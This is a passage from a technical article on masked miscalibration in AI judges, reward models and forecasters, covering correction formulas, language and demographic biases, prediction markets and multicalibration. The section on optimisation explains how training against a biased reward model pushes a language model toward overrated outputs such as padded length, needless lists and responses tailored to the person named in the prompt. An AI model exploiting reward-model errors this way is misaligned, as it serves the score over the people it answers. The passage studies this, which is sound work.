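This doesn't count as masked miscalibration, because "correct" and "incorrect" are known only after someone has checked the answers, so they can't serve as the two groups. Grouping answers this way would also make every uncertain judge look biased, even a perfectly calibrated one, because any score below 1 is too low for an answer that turns out to be correct, and any score above 0 is too high for one that turns out to be incorrect.

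The same caution applies to scales with more than two levels. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) reviews findings that AI evaluators avoid the ends of the scale, marking the best work too low and the worst too high. Any rater who is unsure and hedges sensibly should do this to some extent. This is evidence of miscalibration only if the work that *received* a given mark turns out to be better or worse than that mark.

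The model that wrote an answer, by contrast, is known when the judge scores it, so answers can be grouped by model. In the student study, the share of valid feedback ranged from 86.5% for GPT-4 to 95.4% for Claude 3 Opus. A judge with the illustrative rates would overstate the first figure by 6.7 points and understate the second by 0.4 points. The actual judges mostly overestimated validity, but their estimates for Qwen Coder Plus, whose feedback was valid 92.8% of the time, ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%.

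These judges are older than the best current ones, and they had no correct solution to compare against. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten recent models as judges, gave them the right answer along with each response, and found an average accuracy of 96.5%. That figure may be a little high, because near-unanimous agreement among the judges themselves determined most of the labels. Judges with similar accuracy still made opposite mistakes. On items where at least 90% but not all of the judge set-ups agreed, GPT-5.5's errors were all rejections of correct responses, while Gemini 3.7 Flash only erred by passing incorrect ones.

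In the same experiment, models and simpler programs rated the sentiment of sentences on a seven-point scale. One program, TextBlob, had an average bias of only 0.02 points, compared with 0.07 for the AI judges, because its positive and negative errors cancelled more completely. Its typical error on a single sentence was larger than theirs.

### Correcting a pass rate

If an evaluator knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, it is possible to work backwards from the pass rate to the true accuracy. Sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of correct answers the judge passes. Specificity, $q_0$, is the share of incorrect answers it rejects. The pass rate is then

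$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta),$$

and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI judges, using a sample of human-labelled answers to estimate the two rates. For the illustrative judge, with a pass rate of 89.7%, the correction gives $(0.897+0.25-1)/0.21 = 0.70$, the true accuracy.

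The denominator is called Youden's $J$. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Dividing by a small $J$ magnifies any error in the inputs. Suppose we make the correction using a figure of 25% for the share of incorrect answers the judge catches, but the true share is 20%. If the model's true accuracy is 70%, the judge will pass 91.2% of its answers, and the corrected estimate of the model's accuracy will be 77%, seven points too high.

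Estimating the rates well also takes a fair number of labels. For a judge with sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7 and a pass rate of 0.3, Lee and colleagues calculate that an interval less than 10 points wide requires about 200 human-labelled answers, even with unlimited unlabelled ones.

The correction is attractive because it still works when the proportion of correct answers changes, but it assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In Lee and colleagues' notation, $\Pr(\hat Z \mid Z)$ must be equal in the labelled sample and the new data, where $Z$ is the truth and $\hat Z$ is the judge's verdict. If the error rates vary with something observable, such as response length, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating them separately at each length, correcting each part and averaging the results.

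Jain and colleagues make the same assumption about judges, and they call it a strong one. It worked well on the student programs, where a related correction based on human labels for five models kept the largest error to 1.2 points. But it may not hold for other models and tasks, and it fails badly in at least one case.

### When the error rates depend on who wrote the answer

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answer multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, which have known correct answers. Two AI judges then read each model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The biology results were as follows.

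| Judge | Model judged | Truly correct | Passed by judge | Mean residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | Gemma 3 | 76.6% | 69.9% | +0.07 |
| Mistral Large | Qwen 2.5 | 71.8% | 82.6% | −0.11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 3 | 76.6% | 66.7% | +0.10 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 2.5 | 71.8% | 78.2% | −0.06 |

Both judges underrated Gemma 3 and overrated Qwen 2.5, and the 95% intervals for all four pass rates exclude the true accuracy. These real errors have opposite signs and almost cancel when we pool the two models, so the average bias is only about 0.02 in size for either judge.

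Gemma 3's true pass rate was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's, but the two judges' raw pass rates put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Developers may want to save on labelling by estimating a judge's error rates on one model and reusing them for the next, so Fiedler estimated them on Qwen 2.5 and used them to correct both models' pass rates. This increased Gemma 3's apparent deficit to 33.0 points with Mistral Large as the judge and 21.8 with Gemma 4, and neither 95% interval came near zero.

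The algebra explains why. With shared error rates, $q_0$ drops out of the difference:

$$\hat\theta_G - \hat\theta_Q = \frac{p_G + q_0 - 1}{J} - \frac{p_Q + q_0 - 1}{J} = \frac{p_G - p_Q}{J}.$$

The correction only divides the raw difference by $J$. Since $J$ is between 0 and 1 for any imperfect judge that beats chance, a shared correction enlarges the difference but can't change its sign. For Mistral Large on Qwen's answers, $J$ was 0.38, so the corrected difference is $-0.127/0.38$, or about −0.33.

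The assumption of stable error rates was wrong here, since Mistral Large passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Estimating the rates separately for each model removed the confident wrong answer but gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. Fiedler had more success with prediction-powered inference, which starts from the accuracy measured on human-labelled answers and refines it using the judge's verdicts. This method got the sign right, but its estimates of about 14 points were nearly three times the true difference.

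On the law questions, errors in the same direction cancelled when the two models were compared. Mistral Large passed 72.3% of Gemma 3's answers, though only 33.4% were correct, and 69.8% of Qwen's, though only 30.8% were correct. Both pass rates were about 39 points too high, so the gap between them was 2.5 points, close to the true gap of 2.6. A judge can therefore be badly wrong about both models and still compare them accurately. If its errors run in opposite directions, they can cancel in the average but reverse the comparison.

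In Fiedler's data, the errors also run in opposite directions by subject. For Gemma 3's answers, Mistral Large's pass rate was 3.8 points too high in mathematics and 6.7 points too low in biology. Both models are fairly weak and the data cover only a handful of subjects, so the size of the errors may not carry over to stronger models. But every case has a checked answer, which is rare in studies of AI judges.

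Studies of essay grading have also found errors that change sign between subgroups, though they cancel less in the average. In *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (2025), human graders and an AI grader marked 23 models' essay answers to questions from CFA Level III, a professional finance exam. The human marks were 5.6 points higher on average, but the AI gave three of the models higher marks than the humans did, by 0.7 to 3.3 points. Each model wrote only 43 answers, so some of these reversals could be due to chance. The average gap is large enough to reveal that the AI grader is biased overall.

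In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), two Gemini models graded 9th-grade essays more harshly than people did, but not 12th-grade essays. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports unequal treatment rather than opposite errors. Two models gave most mathematics answers nearly full marks regardless of writing style, but marked down essays with informal or non-native phrasing.

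### The same answer in 23 languages

Developers often validate reward models by pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher reward. This check does not detect errors that affect both answers equally, so a bonus for everything written in Hindi would not change the comparison between two Hindi answers. The bonus does matter when someone compares rewards with a fixed threshold, for example to decide which answers pass a safety filter.

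Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, used questions and answers that professional translators had put into 22 languages besides English. They scored the rejected answer from each pair with four reward models and four prompted judges. Although the content was the same in every language, the judges' average marks differed between languages by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a scale of 1 to 5, with Hindi near the top and Italian, French and Spanish near the bottom. Rewards tended to be higher in languages with less text on the web (the rank correlation between reward and amount of web text was −0.81).

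The researchers then set a single threshold for each reward model at the median score and counted how many answers in each language passed. The gap in pass rates between the most and least favoured languages averaged 33 percentage points over four categories of question and reached 43 on difficult chat questions. On safety questions, one reward model passed 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones, although its pairwise accuracy was high in both English (93%) and Ukrainian (87%). One of these answers accepted the premise of a loaded question about free speech. It scored −4.5 in English and failed, while its Ukrainian translation scored +3.6 and passed.

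Two newer judges also showed the pattern, with gaps of 14 to 20 points for GPT-4.1-mini and about 30 to 33 for Qwen3-32B. Correlation with human scores can hide the same kind of shift. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) describes two essay judges whose scores correlated equally well with human scores but differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays.

The language results show that English answers scored lower than Hindi ones. Unless translation changed the quality of the answers, the scores can't all be right. But the experiment had no human judgments of what score each answer deserved, so it can't show whether a reward model underrates English or overrates it less than Hindi. Comparing each language with the average of all languages doesn't settle this, because unequal scores always put some languages above the average and others below it.

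The models gave higher scores in languages whose text they predicted with more uncertainty. This uncertainty can't fully explain the score differences between languages, because language still predicted the score after the researchers controlled for it. On chat questions within a single language, higher uncertainty often went with lower scores.

Subtracting each language's average excess from its scores cut the mean gap in acceptance from 33.4 to 11.6 points. The gap persisted partly because scores were more spread out in some languages than others, and partly because translation changed some answers' scores by amounts that a single offset can't correct. The fix also requires software to recognise the language. When Zhou and colleagues wrapped Hindi content in an English frame, a standard tool labelled 44% of the prompts as English. Under the English threshold, 75% of this mixed content passed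 instead of the intended 50%.

### Annotators and the people in the prompt

Measurements across groups of people have so far mostly shown unequal errors rather than opposite ones. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) tested a reward model on questions designed to reveal social stereotypes. The share of questions on which the correct answer got the highest reward varied by nationality from 33% for Asian people to 55% for Italians. Differences across all the demographic groups were statistically significant. But accuracy doesn't measure the direction of errors, so these results don't show whether the rewards were too high or too low for any group.

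*PEBS* (2026) argues that a reward model trained on pooled ratings fits an average rater who may not match any real person, and that it loses accuracy for individual annotators even when its overall accuracy is high. If two equally active annotators use the scale differently and the model's scores fall halfway between theirs, the scores will be too high by one annotator's standards and too low by the other's. That would be masked miscalibration, but the reported loss of accuracy does not directly measure it.

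*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) kept the response fixed and changed only the race or gender mentioned in the prompt. The same response got a higher reward when the prompt mentioned a white person than when it mentioned a black person. The difference was 0.331 for language-model responses written for the white prompts and 0.153 for those written for the black prompts. Again, there is no human standard for the right reward, so the finding shows unequal treatment.

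Methods such as GRPO, which the experiment used, compare several responses to the same prompt, so a bonus that all of them receive cancels out, but the difference between 0.331 and 0.153 remains. That difference means the reward model gives higher scores to responses tailored to the person in the prompt, and training will therefore make the language model more likely to tailor its responses.

### How optimisation finds the overrated answers

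So far the cases have been a fixed sample. But developers use reward models to choose answers, and choosing by reward favours answers whose reward is too high. Suppose a language model writes two kinds of answer equally often, both equally good. The reward model overrates one kind by 1 point and underrates the other by 1 point, so its average error is zero. A developer generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-$n$. The chosen answer is an underrated one only if all $n$ are, which has probability $2^{-n}$. The average overrating of the chosen answer is therefore

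$$(1 - 2^{-n}) - 2^{-n} = 1 - 2^{1-n}.$$

This is 0 for a single answer, 0.5 for two and 0.99 for eight. The reward model hasn't changed, but the errors no longer cancel, because selection has removed nearly all the answers with errors of one sign.

Real answers also differ in quality, so selection usually finds some genuine improvement. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, with variances $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, an answer whose reward is $R$ above average owes an expected

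$$\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\,R$$

of that to error. When the variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real and half is not. Selecting more aggressively increases both halves.

Training a language model with reinforcement learning does something similar, except that it changes which answers the model writes. A standard version maximises the reward minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the original model. The optimal model multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward. With rewards 2 points apart and $\beta = 0.5$, the odds of an overrated answer rise by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55, and its share of the output rises from 50% to 98%. An evaluation would find no average bias on the original answers but an average overrating of nearly 1 point on the new ones.

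Length is the best-known example. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that longer answers win slightly more often in human preference data, and that training on those preferences greatly amplifies this tendency. List formatting had a stronger advantage in the training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined. When only one of two answers used a list, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time. A reward model that learns to favor longer answers and lists in general will often be right, but a language model trained against it can make answers longer or add lists where this doesn't help.

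Removing the credit for length altogether can also cause errors, because people sometimes want a longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two methods that made rewards depend less on length but also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response.

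## Opposite errors in forecasters

We can't tell an event's true probability from a single outcome, so it is hard to say how wrong one forecast is. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by asking about how long people live, for which the probabilities are known. In its test, LifeEval, a language model is given a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the person's age at death, then states the probability that the guess is right to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

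The true probability comes from US Social Security life tables, which give the chance $q_i$ that someone who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. Let $S_i$ be the chance that the person in the question survives to age $i$. A guess of $k$ with a radius of $r$ years is then right with probability

$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\, q_i .$$

The score $s$ is the model's stated probability, and $p - s$ is its expected residual, without the noise from individual deaths.

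A wider radius makes the question easier. Across 11 models, scores on the hardest version, with a radius of one year, averaged 34.2%, about 25 points above the guesses' actual 9.6% chance of being right. On the easiest version, with a radius of 20 years, scores averaged 80.5%, which was 11.5 points below the actual 92.0% chance.

These averages combine five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and six ordinary chat models. All eleven date from 2024 and 2025.

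| Model | Mean score | Mean true probability | Mean residual | Hard-easy coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 53.1% | 54.5% | +0.014 | 0.180 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.8% | 54.0% | +0.042 | 0.327 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.2% | 54.4% | −0.028 | 0.053 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.4% | 53.8% | +0.004 | 0.092 |
| OpenAI o3 | 54.1% | 54.2% | +0.001 | 0.189 |
| Five reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% | +0.007 | 0.168 |
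| Six chat models | 66.5% | 52.8% | −0.137 | 0.732 |

The reasoning models had almost no average bias. The last column shows how their errors changed with difficulty, which Michael and colleagues define as 1 minus the highest probability that any guess could achieve. They regressed the score minus the true probability on difficulty. A coefficient of zero means the error is the same on hard and easy questions, and a positive coefficient means the scores rise relative to the true probability as questions get harder.

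The paper shows each model's errors by radius only in a graph, but the coefficients allow a rough estimate. Claude Sonnet 3.7's average bias was only 1.4 points, but a straight line with a slope of 0.180 puts its scores about 7 points too high when the best guess has a 10% chance of being right and about 8 points too low when it has a 92% chance.

Some models may have memorised the life tables. An AI judge found clear use of specific table values in over 70% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which have the two smallest coefficients, and in half of o3's. It found this in only one of Sonnet 3.7's 751 answers. Sonnet 3.7's coefficient was almost the same, at 0.177, when calculated only from answers with no sign of the tables, so it is the cleanest example of the five.

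Expected calibration error (ECE) detects part of this problem because hard questions mostly get lower scores than easy ones, so many of the opposite errors fall in different bins. Sonnet 3.7's ECE was 0.040, about three times its average bias.

### Confidence that moves too little

Psychologists call overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones the hard-easy effect, which Lichtenstein and Fischhoff described in people in 1977. It arises when confidence changes less than accuracy. From the hardest version of LifeEval to the easiest, the true probability rose by 82 points, but the average confidence score rose by only 46.

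A simple formula shows why the errors have opposite signs. Suppose a forecaster starts from a typical probability $m$ and moves only a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards the true one:

$$s = m + \lambda(p - m), \qquad p - s = (1-\lambda)(p - m).$$

If $\lambda$ is below 1, scores are too high when $p$ is below $m$ and too low when it is above. If $m$ equals the average of $p$, the average bias is zero however small $\lambda$ is.

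When the guesses are close to the best possible, the hard-easy coefficient is roughly $1-\lambda$, so the reasoning models' confidence moved on average about 83% as far as it should have. Claude Haiku 3, a chat model with a coefficient of 0.996, hardly adjusted its confidence. It stayed close to its average of about 80% whether the guess had to be within one year of the right answer or within twenty.

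Michael and colleagues attribute the hard-easy effect to confidence being a noisy signal of accuracy. A forecaster that can't tell which questions are hard has good reason to keep its confidence near the average, and its scores can still be calibrated. Anyone who later sorts the questions by how often forecasters got them right would find the effect anyway. That explanation doesn't work for LifeEval, because each question includes the radius, age and sex. These features are available when the model gives its score, so they define proper groups.

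The same paper reports a larger contrast on exam questions, where the score is the model's confidence in its own answer. On 86 logic questions from the LSAT, a law school admission test, Sonnet 3.7's confidence averaged 80.9%, but it got only 41.9% right. On 173 SAT reading questions, its confidence averaged 84.2% and it got 97.7% right. The average residual is −0.39 on the logic questions and +0.14 on the reading questions, but only −0.04 when the two sets are pooled. Because average confidence was similar on both sets, many of the answers probably fall in the same confidence bins, where the opposite errors would partly cancel in ECE as well.

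Which questions are hard depends on the model. On the same LSAT questions, o3 got 96.5% right with an average confidence of 81.5%, so its confidence was too low, while Sonnet 3.7's was far too high. A correction fitted to one model could therefore make another model's calibration worse.

### The same price in politics and weather

Prediction markets provide far more data on real events. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens, so people read a price of 75 cents as a probability of 75%. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, examined 353 million trades on the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket. On Kalshi, contracts priced at 75 cents paid out an estimated 88.6% of the time in politics and 69.1% of the time in weather.

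At a price of 0.75, the residuals are +0.136 for political trades and −0.059 for weather trades. In a sample of 30% political and 70% weather trades at that price, they would cancel almost exactly, and the price would look well calibrated.

The errors also depend on how long remains until the contract closes. Le fitted a logistic regression to the trades in each topic and time period,

$$\operatorname{logit} P(y=1) = a + b\,\operatorname{logit}(\text{price}), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(x) = \log\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

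When $a$ is near zero, a slope $b$ above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. In weather markets, the slope was 0.69 in the last hour and 1.37 more than a month ahead. If we ignore $a$, a price of 70 cents in the last hour corresponds to a probability of about 64%, so the price is about 6 points too high. More than a month ahead, the same price corresponds to about 76%, so it is about 6 points too low.

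Political prices were too close to 50% at almost every horizon. Between two days and a month before the close, the slope was 1.83, so a price of 70 cents implied a probability of about 83%, and a price of 30 cents about 17%. This is the hard-easy formula again, with $m$ at one half and movement measured in log-odds. Errors can therefore cancel within a single topic. If half the political trades are at 30 cents and half at 70, the mean residual for politics is zero, even though every price is off by 12 or 13 points. To find such errors, an evaluator has to check each price level within the topic.

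The political pattern is the best supported of these results, because it also appears on Polymarket, where the average slope was 1.45. The individual slopes are less certain, because the Kalshi trades cover only 6,609 political contracts and all trades in a contract share one outcome. Le estimates that about half of the raw variation in slopes on Kalshi could be noise.

People set these prices, so they aren't evidence of errors in AI forecasters, but they matter because developers may train a forecaster to match market prices or grade its forecasts against prices before the events resolve. Suppose the market puts a political event at 0.75 and the right probability is 0.886. An AI forecaster that gives 0.886 gets a squared error of 0.018 against the price, while one that copies the market gets an error of zero. A forecaster trained this way would learn the market's errors in politics and its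 opposite errors in weather. Training and grading on resolved outcomes avoids the problem, but developers have to wait for the events to resolve.

### Leaning towards yes or no

Forecasters can also differ in how readily they answer "yes". In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built questions from 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. Some questions ask whether a real advance will happen by a certain date. Others contain an altered claim, for example one with an added condition that the research didn't meet, so the correct answer is "no".

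GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 tended to answer "yes", while GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS tended to answer "no". Only DeepSeek R1 was fairly balanced. The paper's main accuracy figure hides these differences because it averages the results on real and altered claims. A model that always answers "yes" gets 100% on the real claims and 0% on the altered ones, for an average of 50%, and a model that always answers "no" gets the same average. All six models scored between 45% and 53%.

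For advances after its training cutoff, and without web search, Claude Sonnet 4.5's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 45 points on the real claims and fell 12 points short on the altered ones. Real and altered claims can't serve as groups, however, because whether a claim is real is the outcome itself. Correct and incorrect answers couldn't serve as groups in the last section for the same reason.

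Wu and colleagues also asked the models when each advance would appear, and here all six erred in the same direction, giving dates that were too late by an average of 5 months for Llama 3.3 and 36 months for GPT-4o. Part of this delay comes from the choice of questions, because the test includes only advances that had appeared by March 2026. It leaves out any that a model expected by then but that hadn't appeared, so even a forecaster with no overall tendency to be late would look late.

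Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, measured a similar lean without using outcomes. They described 60 situations, such as a student taking an exam, and asked each model for the probability of success and, separately, the probability of failure. If the answers are $s^+$ and $s^-$ on a scale of 0 to 100, their measure is

$$\text{Skew} = s^+ - (100 - s^-).$$

A model that gives success 60% and failure 50% has a skew of +10. Of 16 models, 14 had a positive average skew, from +4.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged −5.1 and −7.7. Every model repeated the probability correctly when the description stated it, so the skew appeared only when the models had to estimate.

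Cho and Koshiyama present skew as a measure of internal consistency rather than error, but it does determine one kind of error. Let the true probability of success be $p$, so that failure has probability $100-p$. The two residuals add up to

$$(p - s^+) + (100 - p - s^-) = 100 - s^+ - s^- = -\text{Skew}.$$

The unknown $p$ cancels, so the average bias over the two wordings is exactly minus half the skew. On the probability scale, this bias is −0.05 for GPT-5.4, which has a skew of +10.0, and about +0.04 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

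"Optimism" seems a poor name for the skew because, by the same algebra, swapping $s^+$ and $s^-$ leaves it unchanged. A positive skew shows that a model gives too much probability to whatever the question asks about, but it can't show that the model favours good outcomes. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, gives average estimates above 50 for both success and failure. A model that gives success 80 and failure 20 when the true probabilities are equal is clearly optimistic, but its skew is zero.

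If the results are read as a lean towards "yes", they largely agree with the scientific forecasts. GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 lean towards "yes" in both tests, and Claude Sonnet leans towards "no" in both, though the tests used neighbouring versions of it. The results for GPT-OSS disagree, but the tests used different sizes of that model.

In Cho and Koshiyama's data, some models erred in opposite directions, and changing the topic didn't reverse the direction of a model's errors. The choice of model explained 35% of the variation in skew, while the topic explained 4%. A company that took half its forecasts from GPT-5.4 and half from Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have an average bias of less than 0.01 on such questions, because the two models' biases nearly cancel.

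The skew seems to depend on how developers train a model after its initial training on text. In nine comparisons between a base model and its chat version, this later training raised the skew of all four Llama models and lowered that of all five Qwen models. A new version of a model may therefore skew the other way, even if its overall accuracy is about the same.

### When every topic leans the same way

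Group errors don't always have opposite signs. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All three overestimated the probability of "yes", by an average of 0.12, 0.07 and 0.14 respectively.

Spiro also gives the three models' average error by topic, for about 250 of the questions. The last column below shows the effect of correcting the overall bias by lowering every score by the same amount.

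| Topic | Questions | Mean residual | After lowering every score by 0.116 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 31 | −0.079 | +0.037 |
| Geopolitics | 109 | −0.074 | +0.042 |
| Health | 40 | −0.121 | −0.005 |
| Society | 46 | −0.167 | −0.051 |
| Technology | 24 | −0.249 | −0.133 |
| All | 250 | −0.116 | 0 |

The models overestimate the probability of "yes" on all five topics, though by different amounts. These errors don't cancel out, so the average bias correctly shows that the forecasts are too high. An evaluator who looked only at the average would miss how much larger the bias is on technology questions, but wouldn't conclude that the forecasts were fine.

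After the correction, the average bias is zero, but scores are too low for economics and geopolitics and still too high for society and technology. An error that was visible in the average has become masked miscalibration because, as explained earlier, any group errors that remain when the overall mean error is zero must cancel out. The correction makes the error smaller in all five topics, but the remaining errors no longer show up in the average.

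In the same study, human forecasts from the Metaculus community had an average residual of almost zero (+0.005) on the 59 questions that resolved after November 2022. By topic, the average was −0.17 for health, +0.08 for technology and +0.07 for geopolitics. Chance could easily explain this apparent cancellation, because only six of the questions were about health and eight about technology.

These models are old, and some may have seen the answers in training, since the questions date back to 2019. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions because all three models were extremely confident and right. Knowing the answers would have pulled the scores towards the outcomes, so the true biases were probably larger.

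### What averaging several models can fix

Averaging forecasts from several models is a common way to reduce errors, and it works best when the models make different mistakes. Spiro found that the errors of his three models had an average correlation of 0.77. If $k$ forecasters have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average error is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}.$$

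With three models and a correlation of 0.77, the variance of the averaged error is $0.85\,\sigma^2$. Averaging removes only 15% of the variance, compared with 67% if the errors were independent. By this formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, slightly fewer than the 1.3 that Spiro reports.

Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that the models share. The average of the three models' forecasts has a bias of −0.11 because all three lean towards "yes". Likewise, averaging can't correct the forecasts on technology questions if every model's probabilities are too high. When the models lean in opposite directions, as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 do, averaging their forecasts on each question removes much of the error. This is better than using one model for some questions and the other for the rest, which makes the average bias small but leaves each forecast as wrong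 as before.

The correlation of 0.77 exaggerates how alike the models are, because all three models' errors are measured against the same outcomes. Suppose two forecasters predict the same fair coin flips, and each gives 0.5 plus an independent random mistake with a standard deviation of 0.1. The outcome contributes 0.25 to the variance of each forecaster's error and the forecaster's own mistake adds only 0.01, so the correlation between their errors is $0.25/0.26$, or 0.96. Averaging the two forecasts would still halve the variance of their mistakes, though it can't remove the randomness of the coin.

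More recent evidence suggests that combining models can help. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared 70 AI forecasters on questions from ForecastBench, grouping them by which questions they had answered into 16 sets, some of them overlapping. In 11 of the 16 sets, a pair of weaker models matched or beat the best single model.

Peng and colleagues learned a weight for each model from earlier forecasts. The weights could also raise or lower the combined forecast as a whole, which can correct a bias that both models share. Simple averaging can't do this. They report that recalibrating the models individually doesn't generally explain the improvement, so the second model seems to add information. Adding more models after the second didn't consistently help.

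### Scores by topic, but without signs

The best AI forecasting systems now perform about as well as superforecasters on ForecastBench, but a good overall score does not show whether their forecasts are too high on some topics and too low on others. Forecasting studies often report accuracy, Brier scores or ECE for each topic, but none of these measures shows the direction of the errors.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested four Claude models and two Qwen models on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. Unlike the leading forecasting systems, the models saw only the question and couldn't search for information. The Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192 (lower is better) on questions that resolved after their assumed training cutoff. Always forecasting the overall frequency of "yes" would have scored about 0.216.

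Brier scores varied more between topics than between Claude models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.129 on weather and 0.229 on geopolitics, but part of that gap may be due to how predictable the events are. Comparing two models on the same questions avoids this problem. On the same 34 geopolitics questions, the older Opus 4.1 scored 0.102, although the two models' overall scores differed by only 0.009. Unless this is chance, the newer model made large avoidable errors in geopolitics. The scores alone don't establish whether its probabilities were too high, too low or a mixture of both.

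An evaluator could compute signed errors without new forecasts because ForecastBench already has the probabilities and outcomes, and each of Peng and colleagues' comparison sets has more than 1,000 shared questions. The evaluator would only have to average the outcome minus the forecast probability within each topic and time horizon, then repeat this at different probability levels.

In a smaller study, *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) tested four models on 150 questions, 25 in each of six topics, with and without recent news articles. News raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on finance from 40% to 68% but lowered it on entertainment from 64% to 44%. Its accuracy over all six topics changed by only about 3 percentage points. The changes in finance and entertainment are large in percentage terms, but they amount to only seven and five questions, respectively.

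There also seems to be a problem with the probabilities. Without news, GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities agreed with its answers, that would be impossible. A correct answer would have a squared error of at most 0.25 and a wrong one at most 1, so the Brier score could not exceed

$$0.88\times0.25 + 0.12\times1 = 0.34 .$$

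The likely cause is the prompt, which asked for "yes" or "no" and then a confidence between 0 and 1. That number could mean the probability of "yes" or confidence in the answer just given. The paper's examples include one "no" with a confidence of 0.34 and another with 0.85, which suggests that the models used both meanings.

For signed errors, this ambiguity could be worse than a small sample. If a model is 85% sure that an event won't happen, its probability of "yes" is 0.15. Recording it as 0.85 changes the residual from −0.15 to −0.85 when the event doesn't happen. The recorded probabilities would then seem far too high on topics where most events don't happen, even if the model's actual forecasts were calibrated.

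## Multicalibration: the definition, the algorithm and the guarantee

Computing the mean residual for each topic or language can expose errors that cancel in the overall figures. But this only covers groups that someone thought to check, and errors can cancel again inside those groups. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed a stricter standard, multicalibration, and an algorithm that achieves it.

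They were concerned with fairness. Suppose a bank's algorithm gives everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a mortgage, equal to the community's average repayment rate. The scores are calibrated within the community but far too low for the members who would reliably repay. Checking calibration for a few large groups, such as those defined by race or gender, doesn't reveal the problem. The definition isn't specific to lending, and *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* applies it to the residuals of AI judges.

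### Group averages and group calibration

Let $\mathcal{G}$ be a list of groups, which may overlap, and let $\alpha$ be a small tolerance. Scores are multiaccurate if the mean residual is close to zero in every listed group:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,y-s \mid g\,]\,\big| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } g \in \mathcal{G}.$$

Multicalibration requires this at every score level inside every group:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,y-s \mid g,\ s=v\,]\,\big| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } g \in \mathcal{G} \text{ and every score } v.$$

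Hébert-Johnson and colleagues allow the second rule to fail for up to a fraction $\alpha$ of each group, so a few cases with an unusual score can't determine the result.

The scores in this invented example are multiaccurate but not multicalibrated. An AI judge gives the first answer a score of either 0.3 or 0.7, and each row covers 250 comparisons.

| Group | Score | First answer preferred | Mean residual |
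|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.3 | 50% | +0.2 |
| Code | 0.7 | 50% | −0.2 |
| Essays | 0.3 | 10% | −0.2 |
| Essays | 0.7 | 90% | +0.2 |

The mean residual is zero for both code and essays, so the scores are perfectly multiaccurate. They are also perfectly calibrated overall, because people prefer the first answer in 30% of all cases scored 0.3 and 70% of those scored 0.7. But within each group, every score is off by 0.2. For code, the scores carry no information about what people prefer. For essays, they are too close to one half, as political prices were in Le's study of prediction markets. These errors appear only when we check each group at each score level.

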